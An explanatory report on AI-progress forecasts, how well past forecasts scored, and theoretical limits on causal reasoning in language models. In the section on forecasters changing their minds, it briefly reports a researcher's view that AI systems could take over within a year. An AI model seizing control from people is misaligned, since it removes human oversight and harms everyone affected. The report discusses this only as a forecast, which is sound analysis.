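In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development a lot. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. From METR's figures, they calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

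The new forecast drew on several methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
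| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software alone can cause an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent. Several use data from Anthropic or METR's estimates about Anthropic, so an error in either could affect several methods at once. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were only 1.3 times, in which case AI could hardly have contributed a speed-up of 1.7 times.

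The February date also comes from a model that had just made a bad prediction. Keeping only the runs that match the new evidence helps if the model's structure is right and some of its numbers were wrong, but if the structure is wrong, those runs may match the November evidence by luck. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

### Other forecasters change their minds

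Several others have also moved their forecasts earlier. The forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now thinks that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and has called for a pause until safety and security are much better. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

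Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, presents Christiano's and Patel's forecasts as reactions to METR's assessment. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how quickly their research was going. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration kept compounding, but calls this a naive extrapolation.

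When several forecasters change their forecasts after reading the same document, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had relied on a separate source. Tadepalli thinks people are changing their minds too quickly. He points to Google DeepMind, which many observers, including him, no longer considered a leader because its internal models seemed weaker. If better internal AI now decided who led the field, DeepMind should have fallen further behind, but its newest Gemini models caught up on public benchmarks. Tadepalli accepts that a gap probably remains between the companies' unreleased models, so this is only weak evidence against a runaway lead.

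*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

### Shortages of data and electricity

The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. Human demonstrations may run short too, because people will struggle to show a superhuman system how to do better. Reinforcement learning is a partial substitute in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer in seconds, but checking an answer in biology may require an experiment that takes months.

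An energy shortage would mainly slow growth in computing power, because electricity limits how many chips a company can run. A software explosion could in theory happen without that growth, but today's progress still depends on it. Cotra assumes that methods and training compute contribute equally to progress. On that assumption, if compute stopped growing, methods would have to improve twice as fast to keep the overall pace the same.

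Progress could stay steady even if AI becomes very good at research. For example, software improvements and growth in computing power might each account for half of normal progress. If AI then doubled the speed of software improvement while shortages of chips and power stopped the growth in computing power, overall progress would continue at about the same rate. That rate would still be fast compared with most technologies, and outside observers would find it hard to distinguish this situation from one in which AI wasn't helping much.

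### From AI research to everything else

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, gave an influential version of the fourth premise. Its chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* argues that automating AI research is enough to cause an explosion, even if AI doesn't automate every job. The resulting superintelligence could solve robotics and speed up other sciences within a few years.

Tadepalli replies that people who expect slow progress usually dispute this step. They can accept that SAR will arrive soon and still think that TED-AI will take much longer, because better AI researchers can't produce data about fields outside AI from nothing. AI research is unusually easy to automate because almost all of it happens on computers, many results have a clear score, and AI companies have detailed records of their own work. METR's assessment covered only the automation of AI research, so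 it isn't evidence that the step from SAR to TED-AI will be quick.

Ord has a similar doubt, because performance may level off on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Even unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of system good at everything. Ord adds that an infinite METR time horizon, which some extrapolations reach within a few years, would mean only that AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests. It could still lack creativity or the ability to learn efficiently from a few examples.

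Mowshowitz expects TED-AI to follow SAR quickly, because a company could use SAR to build better AI. Superhuman researchers might find ways to train models on work that nobody can score automatically, as human researchers did when they trained chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. They might also train models to the same skill with less data. These are reasonable possibilities, but there is much less evidence for them than for the automation of coding. In METR's newer tests, models were weaker at work that needs judgement. The SAR forecasts therefore have a firmer basis than those for TED-AI, and the two milestones could be years apart.

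### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a different reason to expect slow change. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both transformed society. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species and expect it to spread through the economy over decades.

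In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that a long chain of events separates a more capable model from an effect on society, because AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. A hospital, for example, might have to test a new system, satisfy regulators, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so AI can't remove them by learning to improve its own design.

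The claim is mostly about how fast AI spreads, so someone who expects rapid gains in capability can accept it. Chan and colleagues themselves say that superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technological progress, given the time needed for experiments, supply chains and regulation.

But an AI company can avoid most of these steps when it uses its own models for AI research, because it can start using a model the week it is built, without waiting for outside customers to adopt it. Slow adoption in hospitals would do little to stop Anthropic or OpenAI from automating their own research, unless it cut the revenue that pays for their chips. If that research produced a far more capable system, the system might also help with some of the later steps, such as writing the safety case for a regulator.

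In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) broadly agrees with the sceptics but finds none of the sceptical arguments he knows of decisive. He accepts, for example, that huge, sudden transformations are very rare, so a forecast of one in the next few years needs exceptionally strong evidence. But he thinks the best ones show at most that AI will automate research more slowly, improve less evenly and change society more gradually than the most enthusiastic forecasters expect, not that those forecasters are wrong about the direction of change.

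### What happened to programmers' output

Programming is a good test of how quickly capability turns into output, because AI is very good at it and many programmers already use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

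This counts against the idea that organisations always take years to benefit. The firm got what it asked for, with no sign of worse quality on that measure. However, a pull request is only a step towards a product, and developers who know their employer is counting pull requests can split their work into smaller ones.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

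This could happen if writing code were 36% of the work behind a release and the rest, which includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it, took as long as before. Coding 2.8 times as fast would then raise releases by about 30%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the gain should shrink in this way at each step between the model and the user.

Those who expect fast progress can reply that AI could also do the reviewing and testing, so the 36% could grow. They can also point out that an AI company needs more successful experiments to speed up its research, not more downloads, and neither study counted successful experiments. But research has its own slow steps, such as choosing what to test and waiting for a training run to finish. How much faster programmers work is therefore a poor guide to how much faster a whole laboratory works, and forecasters who start from programmers'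 speed have to estimate the other steps separately.

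## How past forecasts have fared

Many forecasts about 2025 and 2026 can now be checked. Most of those about AI's abilities were too low. Forecasts of little change in the wider economy have been more accurate.

### How to score a probability

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, climate change and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. On a question about MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance that models would reach the level they did, and domain experts gave 21.4%, according to the institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

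Under the squared-error rule that LEAP uses, with the outcome counted as 1 because it happened, the scores are:

- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.093)² = 0.82
- Domain experts: (1 − 0.214)² = 0.62

Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, so both groups did worse on this question than they would have by answering 50%. If the models had not reached the level in the question, the superforecasters would have done better than the other group, scoring 0.01 against 0.05.

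A single surprise doesn't prove that someone forecasts badly. If a good forecaster gives each of eleven events a 9% chance, about one should happen. Judging a forecaster fairly takes many questions, ideally with answers that are independent of each other.

### Four surprises in the 2022 tournament

The tournament had three more questions of this kind. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages.

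| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' estimates would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the outcomes were related, because the participants answered before ChatGPT came out, and anyone who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve was likely to be wrong about all four. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. Both groups still look too cautious,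 but the evidence is much weaker than it would be if the four errors had been independent.

The experts' advantage was also limited to AI. Across all the questions whose answers were known, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend will continue. These rules do well when many questions are about rare events or slow-moving quantities, as they were here.

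The participants overestimated green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median domain expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured only 0.01 million.

### What LEAP's panellists expected

LEAP, the institute's monthly panel, began in 2025, so its members had already seen reasoning models. In October 2026, Todd compared several of the panel's forecasts with what happened. The table adds figures from the institute and Epoch AI. Forecasts are expert medians unless otherwise noted.

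| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 41% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

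FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days. The forecast for the end of 2025 was slightly too low. Murphy and colleagues also asked for a range, and the median expert gave a one-in-four chance to a score above 41.3%. The actual result was about 41%, just inside the middle half of the typical expert's range. The longer forecasts were much too low. For the end of 2030, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance to a score above 93%, but a model passed that level more than four years early.

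LEAP scores a range by how far each of its forecasts is from the result. For a median forecast, each point of error adds 0.5 to the penalty. For a 75th-percentile forecast, each point adds 0.75 if the result is higher than forecast and 0.25 if it is lower. These penalties are reversed for a 25th-percentile forecast. A panellist who gave the median expert's three figures for 2025 (23.3%, 31% and 41.3%) would receive a total penalty of about 9. The same person's figures for the end of 2027 (38%, 55% and 70%) would already earn a penalty of at least 51, because the question counts the highest score so far, which can't fall.

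The programming result is less dramatic than it looks because the test was small. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. When the survey opened, the four best models had solved one problem each. The experts forecast 14% for 2026, or about two problems, and 33% for 2030, or five. The institute reported that GPT-5.2 solved five soon after the survey closed in December 2025. Todd gives 53% for the end of that year, or eight problems. The experts' forecasts were too low on either figure, but the size of the error depends on a few problems.

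The time-horizon question stays open until the end of 2026. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, but the longest horizon had doubled before the survey closed. Todd thinks his forecast of six hours is on track.

One apparent underestimate may come from a starting figure that was too low. According to Todd, most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. But the survey gave them a starting figure of about 2%, which the researchers who produced it later revised to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The panellists therefore expected the share to double, while on the revised figures it rose by about 40%, so they may have overestimated the growth even though their forecast was too low.

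Todd is a LEAP panellist, and he chose which forecasts to review. He reports that three of his five formal forecasts fell within the range he gave, while the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed that a benchmark score that had risen from 2% to 4% would later rise from 10% to 12%, when steady progress on a logarithmic curve would have taken it from 10% to 20%.

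### Forecasters who expected fast progress

A different group did much better on benchmarks. The AI Digest, a newsletter, recruited 421 people around the start of 2025, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
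|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

The AI Digest's respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, while LEAP's experts, who answered about half a year later, were ten points too low. This may be partly because the two surveys showed different starting scores. LEAP showed its panellists 19%, from Epoch AI's own test. Many of the AI Digest's respondents probably saw 24%, because the organisers added OpenAI's o3 to the reference figures a few weeks after the survey opened.

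Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant. The data therefore don't support the view that people who expect human-level AI soon are better forecasters. People who make the same forecast of next year's scores can still disagree about how much those scores matter.

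Even this optimistic group greatly underestimated revenue. Its median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Revenue has continued to grow since then. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, You and Bye (2026) put OpenAI's annual rate at over $40 billion and reported $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July 2026.

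Developers can't train a model for revenue the way they train one for a benchmark, so revenue makes it harder to dismiss the low forecasts as a side effect of easy tests. But revenue depends on prices and adoption as well as on what the models can do.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. As Todd points out, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 21 months after the survey and about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

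This forecast was wrong by more years than any other in this section, and it bears on the sceptics' premise that more scale will not supply the missing abilities. But respondents gave the date by which they saw a 50% chance of success, so one who said 2054 had not ruled out 2026. Scoring the answers properly would require each person's probability for 2026.

LEAP's experts gave a median probability of 10% for the end of 2027 and 20% for 2030. Todd gave 7% for 2027, which he calls "woefully off". But LEAP settles the question using reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. If the institute credits AI with a solution before the end of 2027, a 10% forecast gets a penalty of 0.81. If the institute is still checking the proof then, the penalty is 0.01, which is an almost perfect score even though the forecast was badly wrong about the mathematics.

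Some people with inside knowledge had very different expectations. In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, said his company was close to solving one of the problems and expected a result within 12 to 18 months. In June, the Clay institute's president said AI was very far from contributing anything serious to any of them. Murphy and colleagues found that panellists with high forecasts often cited Hassabis, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored such statements or dismissed them as company publicity. Hassabis was nearly right about the timing, although a rival reached a result first.

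### How AI 2027 compares with events

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research causes an intelligence explosion, predicts many quantities at specific dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion that June, but OpenAI reached it in October. This took six months instead of two, so its valuation moved at about a third of the predicted pace.

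A February 2026 estimate put the overall pace of AI progress at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The estimate was later revised to about 75% using data up to July, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%.

The accuracy of the scenario's predictions varied widely. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Progress on time horizons matched a typical run of the group's model at the time, but was only 66% as fast as a curve the group had published, which contained an error.

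The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. In February, grouping the predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, and averaging them one by one gave 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own scenario, though they preferred the lower figures, which made it look worse.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, its explosion would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of through 2027. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to late 2028. Both calculations assume that the pace so far will continue. In February, the group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and the explosion in its model moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. More importantly, everything graded so far comes from the part of the scenario before the explosion, so good marks for revenue and benchmark scores don't show that automated research will cause one.

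### Promises that came too early

Public promises about AI have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions, of which five had reached a verdict by September. Only one came true, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. These four failed:

- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.
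- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that it would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them.

Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that readers would have done well to treat their "six months" as six to 18 months. The ledger's harsher verdict is compatible with his, because the ledger only records whether a prediction came true on time. AI was writing over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, so Amodei was roughly right about one company, but late. Hinton's prediction failed in the ledger because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, but hospitals can keep hiring radiologists even if software reads scans well.

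The ledger is a small project that selects the most prominent claims and has two AI models check its verdicts, so one success in five is not a reliable estimate of how often the people who make such claims are right. Several of the boldest predictions also cannot be judged yet. In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, a period that ends in 2030.

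Less famous people also overestimated progress. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of forecasts with verdicts, includes a prediction that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The highest score it records is 37.2%.

### Growth and jobs

Most forecasters expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. In early 2025, he wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while.

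The forecasters deserve only limited credit for being right about the economy. National output and employment usually change slowly, so a rule that predicts no change did very well in the 2022 tournament. The same forecasters also underestimated how capable AI would be. Their economic forecasts may have been right because AI improved faster than they expected while firms put it to use more slowly, and the two errors cancelled out.

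Technical people also overestimated public concern about technology. The AI Digest's respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.6%.

The same split between abilities and wider effects appeared in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. An analysis for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks and, to a lesser extent, overestimated economic indicators. Revenue at the leading AI companies is now an exception to that pattern, because people and firms are paying for AI much sooner than forecasters expected, though the effect on whole economies is still small.

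### From next year's scores to distant dates

Many short-range forecasts were too low, but this is weak evidence for moving every long-range date earlier. Most of these forecasts were about mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Because the errors have a common cause, they provide little evidence about progress in medicine, management or robotics, which a forecast of human-level AI must also cover.

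The Forecasting Research Institute compared the short-range accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament with their views about the risks humanity faces by 2100, and found correlations that were all close to zero. That result is about risk, not the arrival of AGI, but it doesn't support relying on the most accurate short-range forecasters for long-run predictions.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) casts further doubt on the surveys by noting that researchers have long tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year. The 2016 survey doesn't fit this habit, since its median for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away. The 2023 median was 24 years away, as was LEAP's 2026 median for AGI. Researchers may have shortened their forecasts in response to real progress, or they may now be following the old habit, in which case the predicted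 date will keep moving about a year later every year.

The tournament's next large group of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, their penalties will be 0.98 and 0.83. If he doesn't, both penalties will be below 0.01, and the result will barely distinguish a forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 from one who expects it in 2100.

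## What causal reasoning is and what theory says a model can learn

The second dispute from 2024, over whether language models have made progress in causal reasoning, is partly theoretical. Some researchers argue that a system trained only on text can never learn to reason about causes, however large it becomes. If they are right, high scores on causal questions must come from something other than reasoning, and only a different kind of system could learn to reason about causes.

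### Two treatments for kidney stones

Doctors gave 700 kidney-stone patients one of two treatments, with these results:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 cured (93%) | 234 of 270 cured (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 cured (73%) | 55 of 80 cured (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 cured (78%) | 289 of 350 cured (83%) |

Treatment A did better on small stones and on large ones, but B did better overall. This happened because doctors gave A mostly to patients with large stones, which are harder to cure.

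Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson’s Paradox in Clinical Research*, trace it to an overlooked confounder that is unevenly spread across the groups. A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlate even if neither causes the other. Stone size is a confounder here because it affects both the doctor's choice of treatment and the patient's chance of a cure. Its effect was large. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* points out that cure rates differed by 16 percentage points between small and large stones, but by only 5 between the treatments.

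For a fair comparison, imagine that all 700 patients had received the same treatment. Of these patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones, so the expected cure rates are:

- Everyone gets A: 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49 = 83%
- Everyone gets B: 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49 = 78%

A is now ahead by about as much as it seemed to be behind. The general rule is called the adjustment formula:

P(cured | do(A)) = Σₛ P(cured | A, s) × P(s)

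Here *s* is stone size, and the sum runs over small and large. The notation do(A) means that somebody gives every patient treatment A, whatever the size of their stones. The ordinary cure rate among patients who got A uses the same two success rates but different weights:

P(cured | A) = Σₛ P(cured | A, s) × P(s | A)

Only 25% of A's patients had small stones, so this version gives 0.93 × 0.25 + 0.73 × 0.75, or 78%. In *Causal Confirmation Measures*, the same change of weights changes which of the two treatments looks better.

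### Why the numbers can't settle which treatment is better

The table doesn't show whether to adjust. The same numbers could have come from a study in which a coin toss decided who got which treatment and the two rows were low and high blood pressure, measured a week after treatment, instead of small and large stones.

In this version, 270 of B's 350 patients end up with low blood pressure, compared with 87 of A's, and patients with low blood pressure recover more often. If low blood pressure helps people recover, lowering it is part of how B works. Adjusting for blood pressure would remove that benefit from the comparison, so the overall figures are now the right ones to use, and B is the better treatment.

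Adjusting for stone size alone could also give the wrong answer with the original rows if doctors had tended to choose A for younger patients, because age would then be a second confounder.

More patients would not help with either problem. A table of seven million patients would give more precise percentages, but a reader would still need information from outside the table to know what influenced the doctors' choices and whether the treatment came before or after the factor shown in the rows.

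### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a way to write this outside knowledge down. It has four parts, as Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it: the variables of interest, background variables that the model doesn't explain, an equation that produces each variable of interest from its causes, and the probabilities of the background variables. A model of the kidney-stone data might look like this:

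- size ← f₁(u₁)
- treatment ← f₂(size, u₂)
- cure ← f₃(size, treatment, u₃)

The arrows mean that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. The *u* terms stand for everything else that matters, such as a patient's genes or a surgeon's habits. Size is a confounder because it appears in the equations for both treatment and cure.

An intervention sets a variable by outside action. In the model, do(A) replaces the equation for treatment with "treatment ← A" and leaves the other equations unchanged. Stone size then no longer influences who gets which treatment. A randomised trial removes that influence in practice by assigning treatments at random.

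A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. An example is the claim that a patient who received treatment B and was not cured would have been cured by treatment A. To evaluate this claim, one works out which background conditions fit what happened to her, keeps those conditions, changes her treatment to A and solves the equations again.

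### Pearl's ladder

Judea Pearl ranks causal questions on a ladder with three levels:

| Level | Activity | Question about kidney stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Seeing | Are patients who got A cured more often than patients who got B? |
| 2. Intervention | Doing | Would more patients be cured if everyone got A? |
| 3. Counterfactual | Imagining | Would this patient, whom B failed to cure, have been cured by A? |

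Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented example to show how much the answers can differ. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves all the resistant patients but kills everyone else. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors can't see resistance, but they mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have.

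- **Seeing:** Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't.
- **Doing:** If everyone took the drug, 25% would survive. If nobody did, 40% would.
- **Imagining:** Of the patients who went without the drug and died, it would have saved only about 2%. Of those who went without it and survived, it would have killed about 89%.

Someone with only the survival records would probably recommend the drug to everyone, with terrible results. The doctors in the example were right to give it to the patients they chose. Anyone with the equations can calculate all of these figures, but researchers usually have only data.

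### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level of the ladder almost never determine the answers to questions at higher levels. For almost any structural causal model, another model would produce exactly the same data at the lower level but give different answers at the higher levels. Here, "almost any" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have zero probability of being an exception.

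One of their examples uses only two hidden coin tosses per patient. In one possible world, the first coin decides whether a patient takes a treatment and the second decides whether she recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In another, patients take the treatment only when their two coins match. Those with heads on the first coin recover whether or not they take it. The treatment would cure patients with tails on the first coin and heads on the second, but they never take it because their coins don't match.

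The records from these two worlds are identical, with half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recovering. But if a doctor made everyone take the treatment, the recovery rate would stay at 50% in the first world and rise to 75% in the second. However many of these records the doctor collected, they would not show which world the doctor was in.

Experiments rarely settle counterfactuals. A trial might find that half of the treated patients recover and half of the untreated patients do too. The treatment could be useless, or it could cure some people and harm just as many. A family couldn't learn from the trial's results alone whether the treatment killed a particular patient.

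*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a related result using a different definition of "almost any". It shows that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a meagre set of causal models, meaning a set that is negligibly small in a topological sense.

Researchers can still draw causal conclusions from observations, and often do, by adding assumptions, such as that only stone size influenced both the doctors' choices and whether patients were cured. Bareinboim and colleagues make this point too, and much of their work examines which assumptions are enough.

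### Does the theorem apply to language models?

The argument that language models can't reason causally goes like this:

1. A language model learns by predicting a fixed body of text, so it only ever observes.
2. Observations almost never settle questions about interventions or counterfactuals.
3. A language model therefore can't learn to answer those questions, whatever its size.

Pearl reached a similar conclusion about machine learning before ChatGPT, writing that a system that only optimises some property of its data stays on the first level of the ladder. Bareinboim and colleagues add that a system able to represent only one level can't reach the next, however much data or computing power it has. If this applied to language models, it would prove the sceptics' premise that scaling them up won't give them causal reasoning.

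The argument fails because the theorem is about data that come directly from the system in question, such as the records of 700 people with kidney stones, whereas text can also describe the results of interventions. Reading "In a randomised trial, A cured more patients than B" is an observation, but the sentence describes the result of an intervention. A model that learns to predict such sentences can answer the question about kidney stones without working it out from patient records.

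Pearl has accepted this. In 2023, he told the science writer Dana Mackenzie, his co-author on *The Book of Why*, that ChatGPT had made him reconsider his proof. He said the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and text may contain information from the second and third levels.

Mackenzie (2023) reports in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* that Pearl gave ChatGPT a puzzle from the book he and Mackenzie wrote. A captain gives a signal, two soldiers fire, and a prisoner dies. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. He would not have, because the second soldier's shot would have killed him. ChatGPT first remarked on the danger of shooting people, but after more prompting it gave what Pearl called an A+ answer.

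Pearl said that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own, and that someone who asked it about inoculations, in a problem with the same structure as the puzzle, would have to prompt it again from scratch. He rated reinforcement learning higher, at "level one and three-fourths", because a program that plays chess learns what its own moves lead to. But in his view such a program can't infer anything about a move it has never tried, or about the effect of combining two interventions. This seems too strong, since a neural network can estimate the value of an untried move from similar ones, though the estimate may be wrong.

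The premise that language models learn only from observation has also become less accurate since 2023. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, and agents run code and see the results. These are real interventions, but mostly on computer programs. A model can learn from them how changing a line of code affects a program, but not how changing a treatment affects a patient.

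### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, agree that text offers a way around the theorem, but they think language models recite causal facts from text without reasoning about them. For example, a scientist could discover that higher places are colder by measuring altitude and temperature in many places and working out which causes which, while a language model can get this fact from Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues argue that by "understanding" people mean learning from the measurements, not reading the article.

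They describe the text with a "meta causal model", whose variables are causal facts about some other system. For example, by observing an encyclopaedia's description of how altitude affects temperature, a reader can learn what would happen to the temperature if somebody carried a thermometer up a mountain.

They conjecture that a language model gets a causal question right only when its training data contained the answer and giving that answer was the best way to reduce its training error. This would explain why models get some causal questions right and others wrong, since texts contain both true and false claims and a model would repeat both.

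They say that to prove the conjecture, someone would have to identify the process that put the causal facts into the text, show that those facts are the best answers under the training objective, and show that models give those answers. They consider the first two steps infeasible or extremely difficult, so they test only whether models give the right answers. This can't confirm the conjecture, because a model that reasoned about causes would also give right answers.

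One of their own results counts against a strict version of it. They asked models about chains of causes between invented things with names like "Quab" and "Blaong", which no website could have described, and GPT-4 got all six questions right. Six questions are very few, and GPT-4 may have picked up a general rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C, but applying a rule to things nobody has written about is more than recitation.

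A defender of the conjecture could reply, surely correctly, that the rule came from text too. But that reply makes the conjecture much weaker, because people also learn a great deal about causes from what others say and write. Few doctors, for example, ran the trials behind the treatments they prescribe. Unlike a parrot, a good doctor can apply that knowledge to a patient whose combination of problems is in no textbook. It is therefore more useful to ask how far a model's causal knowledge carries over to new cases than whether it came from text.

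### Learning to experiment by watching

A system might also learn from text how to find causes it has never read about. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* whether someone could become a scientist by reading about other people's experiments, and then make discoveries with experiments of their own.

They tested this with a small neural network and a simulated system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every round. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then used the results to push a chosen variable as high as possible. The network learned only by imitating records of the expert and never acted for itself during training.

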